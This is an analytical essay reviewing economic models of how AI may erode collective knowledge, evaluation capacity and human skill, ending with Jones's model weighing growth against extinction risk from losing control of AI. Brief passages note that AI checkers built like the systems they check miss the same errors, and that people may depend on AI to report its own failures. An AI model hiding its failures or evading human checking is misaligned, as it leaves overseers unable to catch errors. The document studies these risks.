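The moderately accurate AI does more good than harm. It raises people's chance of getting their own case right by about 20 percentage points and lowers their chance of getting the general part right by about 12. Moving to the more accurate AI raises the first chance, which was already high, by only 7 points and lowers the second by more than 30. Long-run payoffs peak at an AI precision of about 1.5 and fall below the no-AI level beyond about 3.8.

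Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this rise and fall holds generally, as long as people start with at least a little knowledge of their own cases. The best precision for AI advice is always finite. For some parameter values it is zero, in which case any AI advice lowers long-run welfare.

The damage takes time to appear. When the AI with precision 6 arrives, the first cohort still has the old stock of general knowledge, and its payoff rises from 0.66 to 0.93. Payoffs then decline, and the eleventh cohort is the first to do worse than it would have done without AI.

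By the end, a person's payoff would fall from 0.50 to 0.35 if they alone gave up the AI, because they would still have to work with the depleted general knowledge. Everyone would eventually gain if they all gave up the AI together.

### When general knowledge disappears completely

In the example, general knowledge shrinks as AI improves, but it does not vanish at any given level of accuracy. It can vanish when the elasticity of effort is above 4. This elasticity is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1 per cent. In the model it equals 1/(α − 1), which is 1 in the example.

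That number comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain the stock with the effort people choose to make. When the stock is small, halving it reduces the effort needed to about a quarter of what it was. It also cuts the reward for effort by about 29 per cent, because people are less likely to get the general part right. With an elasticity of 1, effort falls by the same 29 per cent. The remaining effort is still far more than the community needs, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 4, effort falls to exactly a quarter. Above 4, effort falls by more than the need for it, and a small stock shrinks towards zero.

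The next table uses an elasticity of 5 and a community of a million, with the other numbers unchanged.

| AI precision | Long-run stock of general knowledge | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 0.68 |
| 1.2 | 5.0 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

When the AI's precision is 1.7, people still do better than they would without AI. If its precision then rises slightly, past a threshold of about 1.8, the community eventually loses all its general knowledge. A government that tracked only how well decisions turned out would see a modest decline just before the collapse and miss that most general knowledge had already disappeared.

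Below the threshold, whether the community recovers from a shock depends on how much shared knowledge it has left. With an AI precision of 1.5, it recovers if its stock of knowledge stays above about 0.03. At 1.7, the stock must be at least 0.12, so better AI makes the community more vulnerable to shocks such as a war or a cut in research funding.

The MIT Stone Center summarises the result for a general audience in *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026). It says that AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it where learning is "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training. This holds at any fixed level of AI accuracy. But the theorem also has a worse case that the summary omits: if accuracy keeps rising without limit, long-run welfare falls towards zero even in these professions.

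The model may overstate how easily a community recovers. If the community in the worked example gave up its AI, it would regain more than 90 per cent of its old stock within four cohorts, because people start making an effort again as soon as it is worthwhile, but real people may have forgotten how. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models users who lose skill the longer they rely on AI, which makes it increasingly hard to stop. In its model, a population returns to working without AI only if someone who stops using it can regain enough skill before abandoning the attempt. That depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they forgot.

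### How much accuracy can a larger community tolerate?

A larger community gets more general knowledge from the same effort per person, so it can tolerate more accurate AI. But the precision it can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its size. Each extra unit of precision cuts the reward for effort by at least 39 per cent. If the elasticity of effort to reward is 1, effort falls by the same proportion, and the community must be at least 1.65 times as large to compensate. If the elasticity is 5, effort falls by more than 90 per cent, and the community must be at least 12 times as large.

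| Community size | Elasticity 1: AI precision beyond which people end up worse off than without AI | Elasticity 5: AI precision beyond which general knowledge disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | Disappears even without AI |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 1.8 |

With logarithmic growth, each further gain of the same size requires connecting ten times as many people, which the internet cannot keep doing. This limit is less worrying when the elasticity is low, because AI would have to make mistakes extremely rare before it left people worse off. In a community of a million with an elasticity of 1, people end up worse off only if someone relying on the AI would misjudge their own case less than about once in 2.7 million decisions. With an elasticity of 5, general knowledge disappears once that error rate falls to about one in eleven. Many AI systems already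 make fewer errors than one in eleven, but none is close to one in 2.7 million outside a few narrow tasks. Nobody knows the actual elasticity, so the theorem may describe a remote problem or a present one.

In the model, the best level of AI precision is also close to the level that causes collapse. As the community becomes very large, the best level approaches 1/α of the level that causes collapse. Collapse is possible only when α is below 1.25, so the best level is then at least 80 per cent of the one that causes collapse. A regulator aiming for the best level would need to measure precision accurately, and would still have to decide whether limiting it is a sensible policy.

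### What if AI adds to general knowledge?

In the basic model, AI tells people about their own cases but adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the assumption most exposed to evidence, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 have made it harder to defend. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension that allows AI to generate "synthetic data". If AI adds an amount *n* to general knowledge in each period, the stock becomes

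X′ = 1/(S + 1/(X + kIe + n)).

The stock of shared knowledge can no longer reach zero, because AI keeps adding to it even if people stop. But more accurate advice still reduces people's effort and leaves a smaller stock than the community would otherwise have had.

The extension near the end of the paper considerably weakens the pessimistic conclusion. In the worked example, people without AI add 1.9 to general knowledge in each period. If AI added 0.09 per period, about 5 per cent of that, long-run payoffs would never fall below the no-AI level, however accurate the advice became. This small amount is enough because the first pieces of general knowledge are the most valuable and a small stock takes little effort to maintain. People would still be worse off than with a less accurate AI that left them reasons to learn.

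However, AI would have to add the right knowledge, since a proof about quantum fields does not update a hospital's resistance table. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar expect synthetic data to work best where a program can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. Where the result is hard to check, a model that learns from its own output may only repeat its mistakes. An AI system could keep the resistance table current if it ordered laboratory tests itself, but someone would have to pay for tests that the individual patient did not need.

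AI could also help people share more of what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of an assistant that helps a clinician turn a difficult case into a published report. In the worked example, an AI with precision 6 would have to roughly triple the general knowledge that each unit of effort produces to bring payoffs back to the no-AI level. That seems achievable, since many doctors publish nothing because they have no time to write. But one tripling would not be enough if precision kept rising. In a second extension of the model, with an elasticity of 1, sharing would have to improve by about 65 per cent for every further unit of precision to stop general knowledge from eventually disappearing.

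How AI pools knowledge also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a companion model in which systems that learn from nearby or topic-specific data reliably improve what people learn. In this model, replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject, and systems that update too quickly also harm learning. By this reasoning, a hospital network's own infection model could be safer for medical knowledge than one general chatbot used by every doctor in the world.

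The basic model also keeps the accuracy of AI advice fixed, so even after a complete collapse, the AI identifies each patient's bacterium as accurately as before. Many summaries of the paper describe a loop in which AI gets worse as human knowledge declines, and Kallel and El Louadi include such a loop in their simplified version. They call declining AI advice the theory's most distinctive prediction, but it follows from their version, not the original. If AI advice stayed good for decades, that would be evidence against their loop but not against the original model.

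Two other models allow AI to deteriorate, which limits the harm in one and causes it in the other. In *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), AI displaces workers at first, but some return as the quality of its data declines and the AI is no longer good enough. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and colleagues, 2026) lets people choose between doing the work, using AI and doing nothing. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that welfare in that model can fall below its level before AI as the AI deteriorates. AI can therefore lower welfare whether or not it stays accurate, but the chance of a natural recovery depends on whether it does.

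### Would people really stop learning?

An elasticity above 4 is high compared with estimates for ordinary work. In a 2011 review, Raj Chetty and colleagues put the response of working hours to pay at well under 1. Learning could be more responsive than paid work, since employers usually notice when someone stops turning up but not when they stop trying to understand. The response may also be much larger for a single activity, such as answering questions on Stack Overflow, than for learning as a whole. But the claim that total collapse is likely needs evidence of an elasticity several times larger than economists usually find.

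Kallel and El Louadi's central criticism is that the model's elasticity has not been measured. They propose following teams or firms that adopt AI at different times and recording how much their members contribute to public repositories, documentation and discussions. They accept that this would not measure the elasticity directly. The study would show how contributions respond to AI, whereas the threshold of 4 refers to how effort responds to its reward. The response over two years could also differ from the response over twenty, after professions have changed their rules and training.

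The threshold depends partly on whether people each contribute a little less or some stop contributing altogether. The basic model assumes that contributions to general knowledge fall in proportion to effort. In another extension, contributions are proportional to e^β, where e is effort, and the threshold elasticity becomes 4/β. If halving their effort led people to share only a quarter as much, β would be 2 and general knowledge could collapse at any elasticity above 2. If people kept sharing most of what they learnt, β might be 0.5 and the threshold would rise to 8. A hospital that required every doctor to send a minimum number of samples would be safer still, because some contributions would then arrive whatever the AI advised.

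The elasticity is probably lower in licensed professions than elsewhere, as Kallel and El Louadi argue, so a collapse in a few fields could go unnoticed in a single average. The average could also overstate the danger if little depended on knowledge in the fields that lost the most of it.

Hollis Robbins raises a different objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. Everyone in the model belongs to the same generation, decides once and leaves, which Robbins compares to a human population without grandmothers. Anthropologists have argued that women past childbearing age helped early humans survive by providing for children and passing on what they knew. Senior doctors, editors and engineers may do something similar for knowledge. They check and teach because they care about their successors or their reputation, so AI advice on individual cases does not remove their reason to do so.

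Robbins points out that such people would have the same effect in the equations as synthetic data. They add to general knowledge in every period, so the stock can't fall to zero. In the worked example above, they would need to supply only about 5 per cent of what the whole community once supplied to prevent a net loss. This is a good objection to the claim that collapse is the natural result of AI progress.

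The argument is less convincing over several generations. Today's senior doctors gained their judgement by working through thousands of cases themselves. If AI takes over those cases, the next generation of senior doctors may have much less to pass on. What they pass on must also be up to date, because the model includes only current information about the world. A retired doctor's memory of which antibiotics worked in 2010 would not help much. Robbins proposes paid positions in which experienced practitioners correct AI output and update professional standards. That would keep their knowledge current, but it would depend on institutions that somebody has to fund, rather than on the presence of older people.

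Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, expects the opposite of what Robbins hopes. Fetzer argues that the economy already pays well for private predictions about individuals and badly for checking, replication and public reasoning, and that AI would widen this gap. Fetzer does not estimate the gap, but the argument is a reminder that experienced people's incentives can weaken too.

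The model also assumes that people try less when general knowledge declines, because their effort is less likely to succeed. Someone whose treatment keeps failing might instead investigate why. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of people who can learn from the world or copy an AI. Copying takes little effort, but copied knowledge goes out of date, and the population as a whole gains nothing from copying. This problem disappears when people learn for themselves after a copied answer fails, but they can do that only if they notice the failure. A doctor whose patient gets worse will notice, but an official who wrongly refuses a benefit may never hear about it.

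Finally, people could use the time AI saves to learn something else. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that they may move to harder problems and share what they find, which could increase general knowledge. They also object to treating all general knowledge as one quantity. AI can easily replace the recall of facts, but is less able to replace an understanding of causes or the ability to judge an answer. If people forgot facts but became better judges, the model would show a loss where there might be a gain. There is little evidence of this so far, at least in programming, where participants in Oertel, Klünder and Hebig's experiment missed more errors in code they had written with AI.

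### What the model shows about offsetting

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a series of genuine improvements can add up to a long-run loss. This result counters the common argument that AI must be making people better off because they choose to use it. In the worked example, each person is right to use the AI, yet everyone ends up with a lower payoff than people had before it arrived. The model supports the dependence argument, which holds that AI's gains depend on human knowledge that AI gives people less reason to produce.

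The long-run result doesn't settle whether the gains offset the losses in total. Acemoglu and colleagues judge AI by long-run welfare, which gives no weight to the cohorts that benefit along the way. In the worked example, with an AI precision of 6, ten cohorts gain before anyone loses. If every cohort counts equally, the accumulated losses overtake the gains at about the 26th cohort. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the losses are nearly three times the gains if a cohort lasts one year, but the gains are about eight times the losses if it lasts five. So how fast general knowledge goes out of date matters as much as whether it does. Resistance tables can be obsolete within a few years, while anatomy hardly changes.

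The most questionable assumption is that advice about one's own case is worthless to someone without general knowledge. A patient who takes the right antibiotic usually recovers without understanding how it works. In the worked example, people who had near-perfect AI but had lost all their general knowledge would be no worse off than people without AI if the AI's advice could still give them about 70 per cent of the full benefit. Agentic AI makes this more plausible because it can act for users without their having to interpret anything.

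Someone or something still has to gather that knowledge. An AI that prescribes antibiotics must find out when a drug stops working, which requires samples from patients and a person or machine to test them. If AI systems collected and checked this information reliably, people could forget much of medicine without their health suffering. But they would then depend on the AI to report its own failures, and hardly any doctors would know enough to notice an unreported failure.

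## Can governing capacity fail while growth still looks healthy?

In theory it can, in at least two ways. *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era* (Nguyen, 2026) models an economy in which some apparent innovation is recycled material that nobody recognises as recycled. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models one in which the extra output is genuine, but people become less able to cope when AI fails. Both models depend on quantities that nobody has measured directly, so their dates and percentages illustrate the danger rather than forecast it.

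### A stock of judgement that runs down

Nguyen divides knowledge into two kinds. Frontier knowledge, such as the discovery of an unknown enzyme, opens up new research. Derivative knowledge, such as a tenth review article about enzymes, recombines what people already know. Data quality, *Q*, is the frontier share of all knowledge, and it starts at 0.85.

A larger share of derivative material makes it harder to discover anything new. In the baseline, frontier productivity is proportional to the square of data quality, *Q*. It is 72 per cent of its maximum at the start, when *Q* is 0.85, and would be only 25 per cent if *Q* fell to 0.5. In addition, 2 per cent of frontier knowledge goes out of date each year. If researchers would add 8 per cent a year when all knowledge was frontier knowledge, they would add 5.8 per cent at a *Q* of 0.85, and the stock would grow by 3.8 per cent. At 0.5 they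 would add only 2 per cent, just enough to replace what is lost, and below that the stock would shrink.

Nguyen assumes that AI helps recombination more than discovery, so data quality falls in the model. The derivative material is then used to train more capable AI, which produces more of it. Recombination also becomes more rewarding as AI improves, so some researchers leave frontier research for it.

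The model's unusual feature is *epistemic capital*, the stock of reviewers, standards and tests that lets a society tell frontier knowledge from derivative knowledge. It runs from 0, where nobody can tell the difference, to 1, where everyone always can. Good peer review benefits people whether or not they contribute to it, so in the model nobody maintains the public stock unless a government pays for it. The public stock starts at 0.70 and loses 3 per cent a year, plus up to 5 per cent more as derivative material accumulates and overwhelms reviewers. Firms keep some private tools for checking their own products, but not enough to replace the public stock.

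"Governance" in this model means screening knowledge, such as deciding which papers to trust or which text to train AI on, rather than controlling AI systems. Part of the argument still applies to controlling AI, because a ministry that audits its benefits software also relies on skilled people, whose numbers shrink unless someone trains replacements. But the model doesn't include anything like a caseworker overriding the software or a court ordering a minister to stop. Better screening of knowledge would not have given Robodebt's critics the power to end the scheme.

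### Fifteen years, then twenty-four

In the baseline, the economy reaches two thresholds if nobody intervenes. After about 15 years it enters what Nguyen calls the governance trap, where epistemic capital is too low to maintain data quality even if everything is screened. After about 24 years it enters the derivative trap, where data quality is too low for frontier knowledge to keep growing.

In the nine years between, frontier knowledge is by definition still growing, so even perfectly accurate growth statistics would not show that society had lost its ability to screen knowledge.

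The gap between the thresholds depends on how fast evaluation decays. When Nguyen lowers the basic rate of decay from 3 to 2 per cent a year, the governance trap arrives after about 20 years, only four years before the derivative trap. Across all the sensitivity tests, the governance trap arrives after 11 to 20 years, while the derivative trap arrives after 17 to 31 years or not at all.

According to an appendix to the paper, a government could still escape the governance trap by spending heavily to rebuild evaluation before the derivative trap closes, because new reviewers would still have mostly good material to learn from. Once both thresholds have passed, no policy in the model can restore evaluation. This result assumes that the country cannot borrow reviewers or tests from abroad, and that reviewers trained on poor material become much worse at their job. When Nguyen weakens the link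 between data quality and the training of reviewers, recovery remains possible.

### How bad judges inflate the growth rate

Innovation statistics depend on people judging what is new. In the model, evaluators recognise all frontier knowledge but mistake a fraction of derivative knowledge for it, equal to e^(−1.2*E*), where *E* is epistemic capital. As *E* falls from 0.5 to 0.3, that fraction rises from 55 to 70 per cent.

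| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier works | 600 | 590 |
| Derivative works | 400 | 480 |
| Epistemic capital | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Derivative works mistaken for frontier works | 220 | 335 |
| Works recorded as frontier | 820 | 925 |

The true number of frontier works has fallen by nearly 2 per cent, but the recorded number has risen by 13 per cent. If the evaluators had stayed as good as they were, the recorded number would have risen by 4 per cent, so most of the apparent growth comes from the evaluators getting worse.

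Nguyen reports that when the economy enters the derivative trap, measured frontier growth is +2.7 per cent a year and true growth is about −1 per cent. The mechanism does imply that measured growth overstates true growth, but the numbers are unreliable. The paper defines the trap's threshold as the point where true frontier growth is zero, so it should not be −1 per cent there. A chart of the baseline covers only negative growth rates, so it cannot show the +2.7 per cent. The paper also gives a long-run rate of −3.4 per cent, although its equations do not allow frontier knowledge to shrink by more than 2 per cent a year. The misclassification formula is also flawed because it implies that even perfect evaluators would mistake 30 per cent of derivative material for frontier knowledge.

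These are growth rates of knowledge, not GDP. GDP could hide the decline for a different reason. Firms in the model can largely substitute derivative knowledge for frontier knowledge when they make things to sell. Starting from the baseline's 85 to 15 split, with the other inputs held at 1, output would be unchanged if frontier knowledge halved while derivative knowledge tripled. Correctly measured output would look stable even though the economy had lost half the knowledge that leads to new discoveries.

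### What a loss of 6.8 per cent means

Nguyen puts the welfare cost of doing nothing at 6.8 per cent of consumption. People living under neglect would need 6.8 per cent more consumption in every year, for ever, to be as well off as people living under the best policy. The loss has three parts:

- 0.9 points come from using people and resources badly at the outset.
- 4.2 points come from slower growth.
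- 1.7 points are what remains, which Nguyen attributes to the value of staying out of the traps.

A loss of this size is serious, but a 6.8 per cent rise in consumption would compensate for it, and an economy growing by 2 per cent a year achieves that in about 3.3 years. In this model, then, a fairly ordinary rise in consumption can offset an irreversible loss of knowledge, which counts against the assumption that irreversible damage must outweigh any gain.

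The 6.8 per cent measures the loss from neglecting evaluation, not the net effect of AI, because both sides of the comparison include AI. If AI with the best policy permanently raised consumption by 8.3 per cent, the GDP gain in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, people would still be about 1.4 per cent better off under neglect than without AI. If the gain were only 1.6 per cent, as in their modest scenario, neglect would leave people about 5 per cent worse off than without AI. In this model, whether people are better off with AI despite neglect therefore depends on how much AI raises output.

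The 6.8 per cent could easily be too low. Nguyen discounts future welfare by 3.5 per cent a year and assumes that extra consumption matters less to richer people. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, a given percentage loss 24 years from now counts about a quarter as much as the same loss today. The paper's headline results also appear to come from a variant of the model. An appendix gives 7.4 per cent for the version the main text describes as the baseline. People in the model care only about consumption, so the estimate also leaves out whatever they would lose by no longer understanding or governing the world around them.

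### Why the order of policies matters

Nguyen argues that governments must rebuild evaluation first, then screen knowledge, and only then subsidise research. Screening achieves little if the screeners cannot tell what is new. Without screening, a research subsidy mostly pays for more derivative work, because AI makes that easier to produce and the funder cannot tell it from original work. Limits on using copyrighted work to train AI come last, because they do nothing about derivative material already published.

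| Policy | Long-run data quality | Welfare gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | – |
| Rebuilding evaluation only | Not reported | 1.5% |
| Screening only | 0.25 | 1.8% |
| Rebuilding evaluation and screening | 0.30 | 3.9% |
| All policies, at levels seen in practice | 0.31 | 4.2% |
| All policies, without that limit | 0.62 | 6.8% |

The two main policies, screening and rebuilding evaluation, are worth 3.9 per cent together, compared with 3.3 per cent if their separate effects are added. But the figures do not support a strict order. Nguyen calls evaluation a precondition for screening, yet screening alone does slightly better than rebuilding evaluation alone.

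Screening alone triples long-run data quality, which is suspicious because the screeners are right only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. This probably happens because screening in the equations certifies some derivative material as frontier knowledge instead of removing it, and that material then helps researchers as if it were a discovery. A real journal would gain nothing from giving better labels to unoriginal papers, so the benefits of screening are likely to be smaller than the table shows.

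A law that requires independent audits of the software that administers welfare benefits will produce certificates even if nobody is competent to do the audits. If the auditors are weak, ministers may become more confident in the software without good reason. A government would avoid this by training auditors for a few years before making audits compulsory, but in the meantime it would have to use the software unaudited or delay using it.

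In the model, each year of delay costs about 0.3 per cent of consumption before the governance trap and about 0.5 per cent after it, which is a serious loss but not a reason to panic.

### Do the numbers describe the real world?

Nguyen calibrates the model with figures from science, but most of them don't measure the quantities in the model. By one estimate, AI had altered 22.5 per cent of computer-science abstracts by September 2024. The model treats such text as a sign of derivative knowledge, but a researcher can use AI to polish an abstract that reports a real discovery. Accuracy in detecting AI-written text fell from about 95 to 74 per cent between late 2022 and mid-2024, which shows that AI text has become more like human writing but doesn't show that reviewers have got worse at judging research.

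The basic rate at which evaluation decays comes from a group of microbiology journals, whose editors had to contact 4.8 potential reviewers per manuscript in 2016 and 6.8 in 2022. This increase is a strain on peer review, but most of it came before ChatGPT, and busy scientists may decline to review without having lost any ability to do it. The model also fails one of its own checks. It implies that people take almost 15 years on average to detect derivative material, whereas journals took about a year and a half to retract randomly generated papers. Nguyen answers that such papers are unusually easy to catch. That is reasonable, but it leaves this part of the model unconfirmed.

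The 15-year figure also assumes that no one maintains public evaluation, but thousands of scientists, examiners and auditors already do, many of them unpaid. By Nguyen's equations, keeping evaluation at its starting level would take about 11 per cent of the people in research and education, as long as data quality stayed at 0.85. Keeping evaluation at 0.4 would take about 4 per cent. A country that did some of this work would reach the governance trap later or not at all.

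The most fragile assumption in Nguyen's baseline model is that a researcher surrounded entirely by derivative papers can discover nothing. A biologist can still look down a microscope, however bad the literature is. When Nguyen lets researchers keep just 8 per cent of their productivity from sources such as direct observation, the derivative trap disappears. Bad papers surely waste scientists' time, but it is hard to believe they could reduce productivity by more than 92 per cent.

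### What if AI is better at discovery?

The loop starts from the assumption that AI helps recombination more than discovery. In the baseline, doubling AI capacity multiplies the output of derivative knowledge by 1.74 and that of frontier knowledge by 1.23. Nguyen acknowledges that the loop breaks if discovery gains at least as much as recombination, because data quality then rises as AI improves. The paper dates from February 2026, months before AI proved and disproved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics. An appendix also assumes an upper limit on how novel AI-generated material can be, and the mathematical results make any low limit implausible.

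They do not show that the assumption is false in general, because data quality depends on the ratio of real discoveries to derivative papers. If AI doubles the number of real discoveries in a field but multiplies the number of derivative papers by five, data quality still falls. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, whereas nobody can run a program to check whether a new theory of inflation is original and correct. The assumption now looks doubtful for mathematics and parts of computer science, but it is still an open question for fields such as economics or public health.

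Researchers could test for Nguyen's loop directly. Each year they could draw a random sample of papers from a field, wait five years, and measure what share contained a result that others had since confirmed and used. If that share held steady while AI use rose, the loop would not be operating in that field. They would have to wait because relying on today's reviewers would bring back the problem of bad judges.

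A reversal would be more certain to restore knowledge than governing capacity. In the model, neglect would still reduce public evaluation by 3 per cent a year or more. A country could then make rapid, genuine scientific progress while the number of people able to judge it fell. Its growth would really be healthy, so correcting the growth figures would not reveal the loss of governing capacity.

### When AI works faster than people can check

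A third model deals with AI systems themselves. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that when AI agents do most of the work, the time people have to check it will limit the economy. A firm checks a task only if the check costs less than it has budgeted. That cost rises with wages and with the time a mistake takes to become visible, and falls with the checker's experience. If experienced staff leave and the remaining staff have half the experience, checking the same task costs twice as much, so the firm leaves more work unchecked.

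The amount of harmful work that slips through is

(1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of work AI does, *s* is the share people can check, and *τ* is how closely the AI's work matches what people want. Suppose AI does 1,000 units of work, people can check 60 per cent of it, and *τ* is 0.9. Then 40 units of harmful work get through. If AI's work grows tenfold and people can check only 20 per cent of it, 800 units get through. Output has risen by a factor of 10 and the hidden harm by a factor of 20.

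This work passes its tests and counts towards GDP, at least until the harm appears. Catalini and colleagues give the example of software that works as intended but has a weakness nobody has triggered yet. They call the extreme outcome a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity is high but produces little of value to people. If investment in checking keeps pace with AI, they expect an "Augmented Economy" instead, in which people share in a large, real surplus.

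Firms will be tempted to let AI do the checking because it is cheap. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the system it checks will miss the same mistakes, so more work will appear verified while more mistakes get through. They assume that this effect is large. It should be smaller when the checker comes from a different developer and uses different data, and smaller still for a proof checker such as Lean, which isn't trained on text. But Lean can't be used to check facts such as whether a benefit claimant lives alone.

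### Growth that is real but fragile

In Meng's model nobody overstates output. Each person has a stock of skill, *k*, and a stock of cognitive debt, *b*, which consists of work that the person produced with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct alone. When AI works, output is *k* × *G*, where *G* is the boost that AI gives. When it fails, the boost is smaller and the debt falls due:

output = *k* × *G*′ − *κzb*.

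Here *G*′ is the smaller boost, *z* is the severity of the failure and *κ* is the loss from each unit of debt. A failure could be an outage, an error in a critical task or a kind of problem new to the AI.

Skill fades over time and grows when people work without AI or practise deliberately. Debt grows with AI use and compounds, because someone who does not understand last year's code will find this year's harder to check.

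| | Early on | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 100 | 80 |
| Boost when AI works | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Output when AI works | 150 | 160 |
| Boost when AI fails | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cost of the debt in a failure | 20 | 60 |
| Output when AI fails | 90 | 28 |

In a normal year, the team would appear to have improved. On average it has, as long as AI fails less than about 14 per cent of the time. If the team had never used AI, its output would have stayed at 100, and it does better than that on average unless AI fails more than 45 per cent of the time. The gains can still be worth having even if the team is more fragile.

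The averages are less reassuring when many teams fail at once. A single team can call in help, but if most teams rely on the same few AI systems, there may be nobody left to help. Output of 28 might mean that a hospital cannot treat most of its patients for a week, and extra output in good years does not undo that harm. Meng proves that expected losses rise faster and faster as debt grows relative to skill, at least near the danger point.

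People in the model judge the risk by how often AI has failed. If they cut their estimate by a tenth after each year without a failure, it falls from 30 per cent to about 10 per cent in ten years. They then feel safer and rely on AI more, which raises their debt and the true risk. After a failure, pressure to meet targets can lead them to repair the damage with more AI. Meng bases this on the economist Hyman Minsky's account of financial crises, in which long calm periods encourage borrowing that leads to a crisis.

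One weakness in the comparison with banking is that the AI's reliability has no effect on the chance of a crisis in Meng's equations. That chance depends on how much debt people have relative to their skill and on how few companies supply the AI, so a system that made fewer mistakes every year would not make a crisis any less likely. In the equations, the quality of AI also declines as people use it more, which is the opposite of what has happened so far. If AI became more reliable faster than people lost skill, perceived and true risk could both fall.

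Meng also concedes that people who understood how the risk arises would not necessarily relax during a calm period. They would need to know how much skill they had lost, which they could not tell from normal output. The simulations use assumed values rather than data, and Meng says the real size of the trade-off is an open question.

### Which signs would reveal a hidden decline

The figures a benefits office already collects are the least useful for detecting a decline in governing capacity, because faster decisions can hide the loss of people able to check them. Rohde calls this "masking". Even a drop in successful appeals is ambiguous, since it could mean that the office makes fewer mistakes or that fewer people can spot them.

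The office could plant errors in its reviewers' files, as a journal could do to test its own reviewers. Whoever plants the errors knows the right answers, which avoids the problem of bad judges. The office would need to plant about 200 wrong decisions in each round to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 90 to 80 per cent. Reviewers should be allowed to use AI tools in the test, since they will have them at work, but some of the errors should be ones that the office's own AI system missed. Otherwise the test could reward reviewers for agreeing with the AI system.

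Managers have to turn the AI off to find out whether the office could cope without it. Meng proposes professional exams without AI and stress tests for organisations that depend on it, mainly to make people practise. These tests would also measure how far people's skills had declined. In a useful drill, staff would decide a random sample of claims by hand for a week, and managers would compare their speed and accuracy with the previous year's results. A steady fall would show growing dependence even if the AI had never failed.

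A ministry could also track the share of its AI's decisions that its staff can check. If the AI makes a million decisions a year and staff have time to examine 5,000 properly, they can check 0.5 per cent. That share would fall to 0.1 per cent if the number of decisions grew fivefold, even if the ministry kept every expert it had. A random sample of 5,000 can still reveal common errors, but it will miss rare ones.

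None of these tests shows what will happen when today's experts retire. Lovett (2026), in a separate paper also called *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, therefore looks at age groups, and regards the disappearance of entry-level jobs in some occupations as a possible early sign that whole professions will decline. Lovett presents that decline as a prediction that research could still refute.

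Fewer junior jobs could also reflect a recession, or a shift of training to universities. A better measure would be how many of each year's entrants can pass the planted-error test unaided after five years. Suppose a ministry needs 100 such people to join its senior staff each year and only 30 of the current entrants are on course to qualify. Its present reviewers might still catch 90 per cent of planted errors, and its output might be at a record high, but the ministry would already know roughly when it will run short of qualified senior staff.

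## How much risk of losing control is extra growth worth?

Growth alone justifies only a small risk of catastrophe, if economists are right that extra money matters less and less to people who are already well off. Longer lives would justify a much larger risk. The acceptable risk also depends heavily on what life would be like after people lost control of AI. If it were no worse than life today, the same reasoning would justify any risk.

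### Growth against years of life

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents the best-known model of this choice. A society can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow quickly but might kill everyone, and must decide how long to leave it on. To keep the mathematics simple, the model assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption forever.

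Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction *g* and brings a probability *δ* of extinction. The extra year is worth the risk as long as

*v*(*c*) < *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The $10 million that US regulators put on a life comes to $250,000 a year for someone with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. By this rule, a permanent 1 per cent rise in consumption is worth a 1 in 600 chance of extinction.

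Jones considers an AI that brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk of extinction a year. The ratio of growth to risk is 10, which is more than today's *v* of 6, so the society should switch the AI on. As people get richer, *v* rises, because another dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The society should switch the AI off when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the table, *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's.

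| Risk aversion | Value of a year of life | Consumption at shutdown | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7*c* − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5*c*² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With risk aversion of 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. With risk aversion of 2, well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. Well-being is then 6 today and can never exceed 7, so people who are already comfortable have little reason to gamble.

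If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, the ratio of growth to risk falls to 5. That is below 6, so the society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. It should accept a risk of at most about 1.7 per cent a year for 10 per cent growth.

People with logarithmic utility should accept any risk short of certain extinction if AI could make consumption infinite. Jones finds this unappealing, which is a reason to give more weight to the lower rows of the table.

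### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that could produce such growth might also cure diseases. Jones therefore builds a second model in which society either adopts AI and faces a one-time risk of extinction at the start, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

| | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
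|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, same death rate | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption, same death rate | 7.1% | 2.6% |
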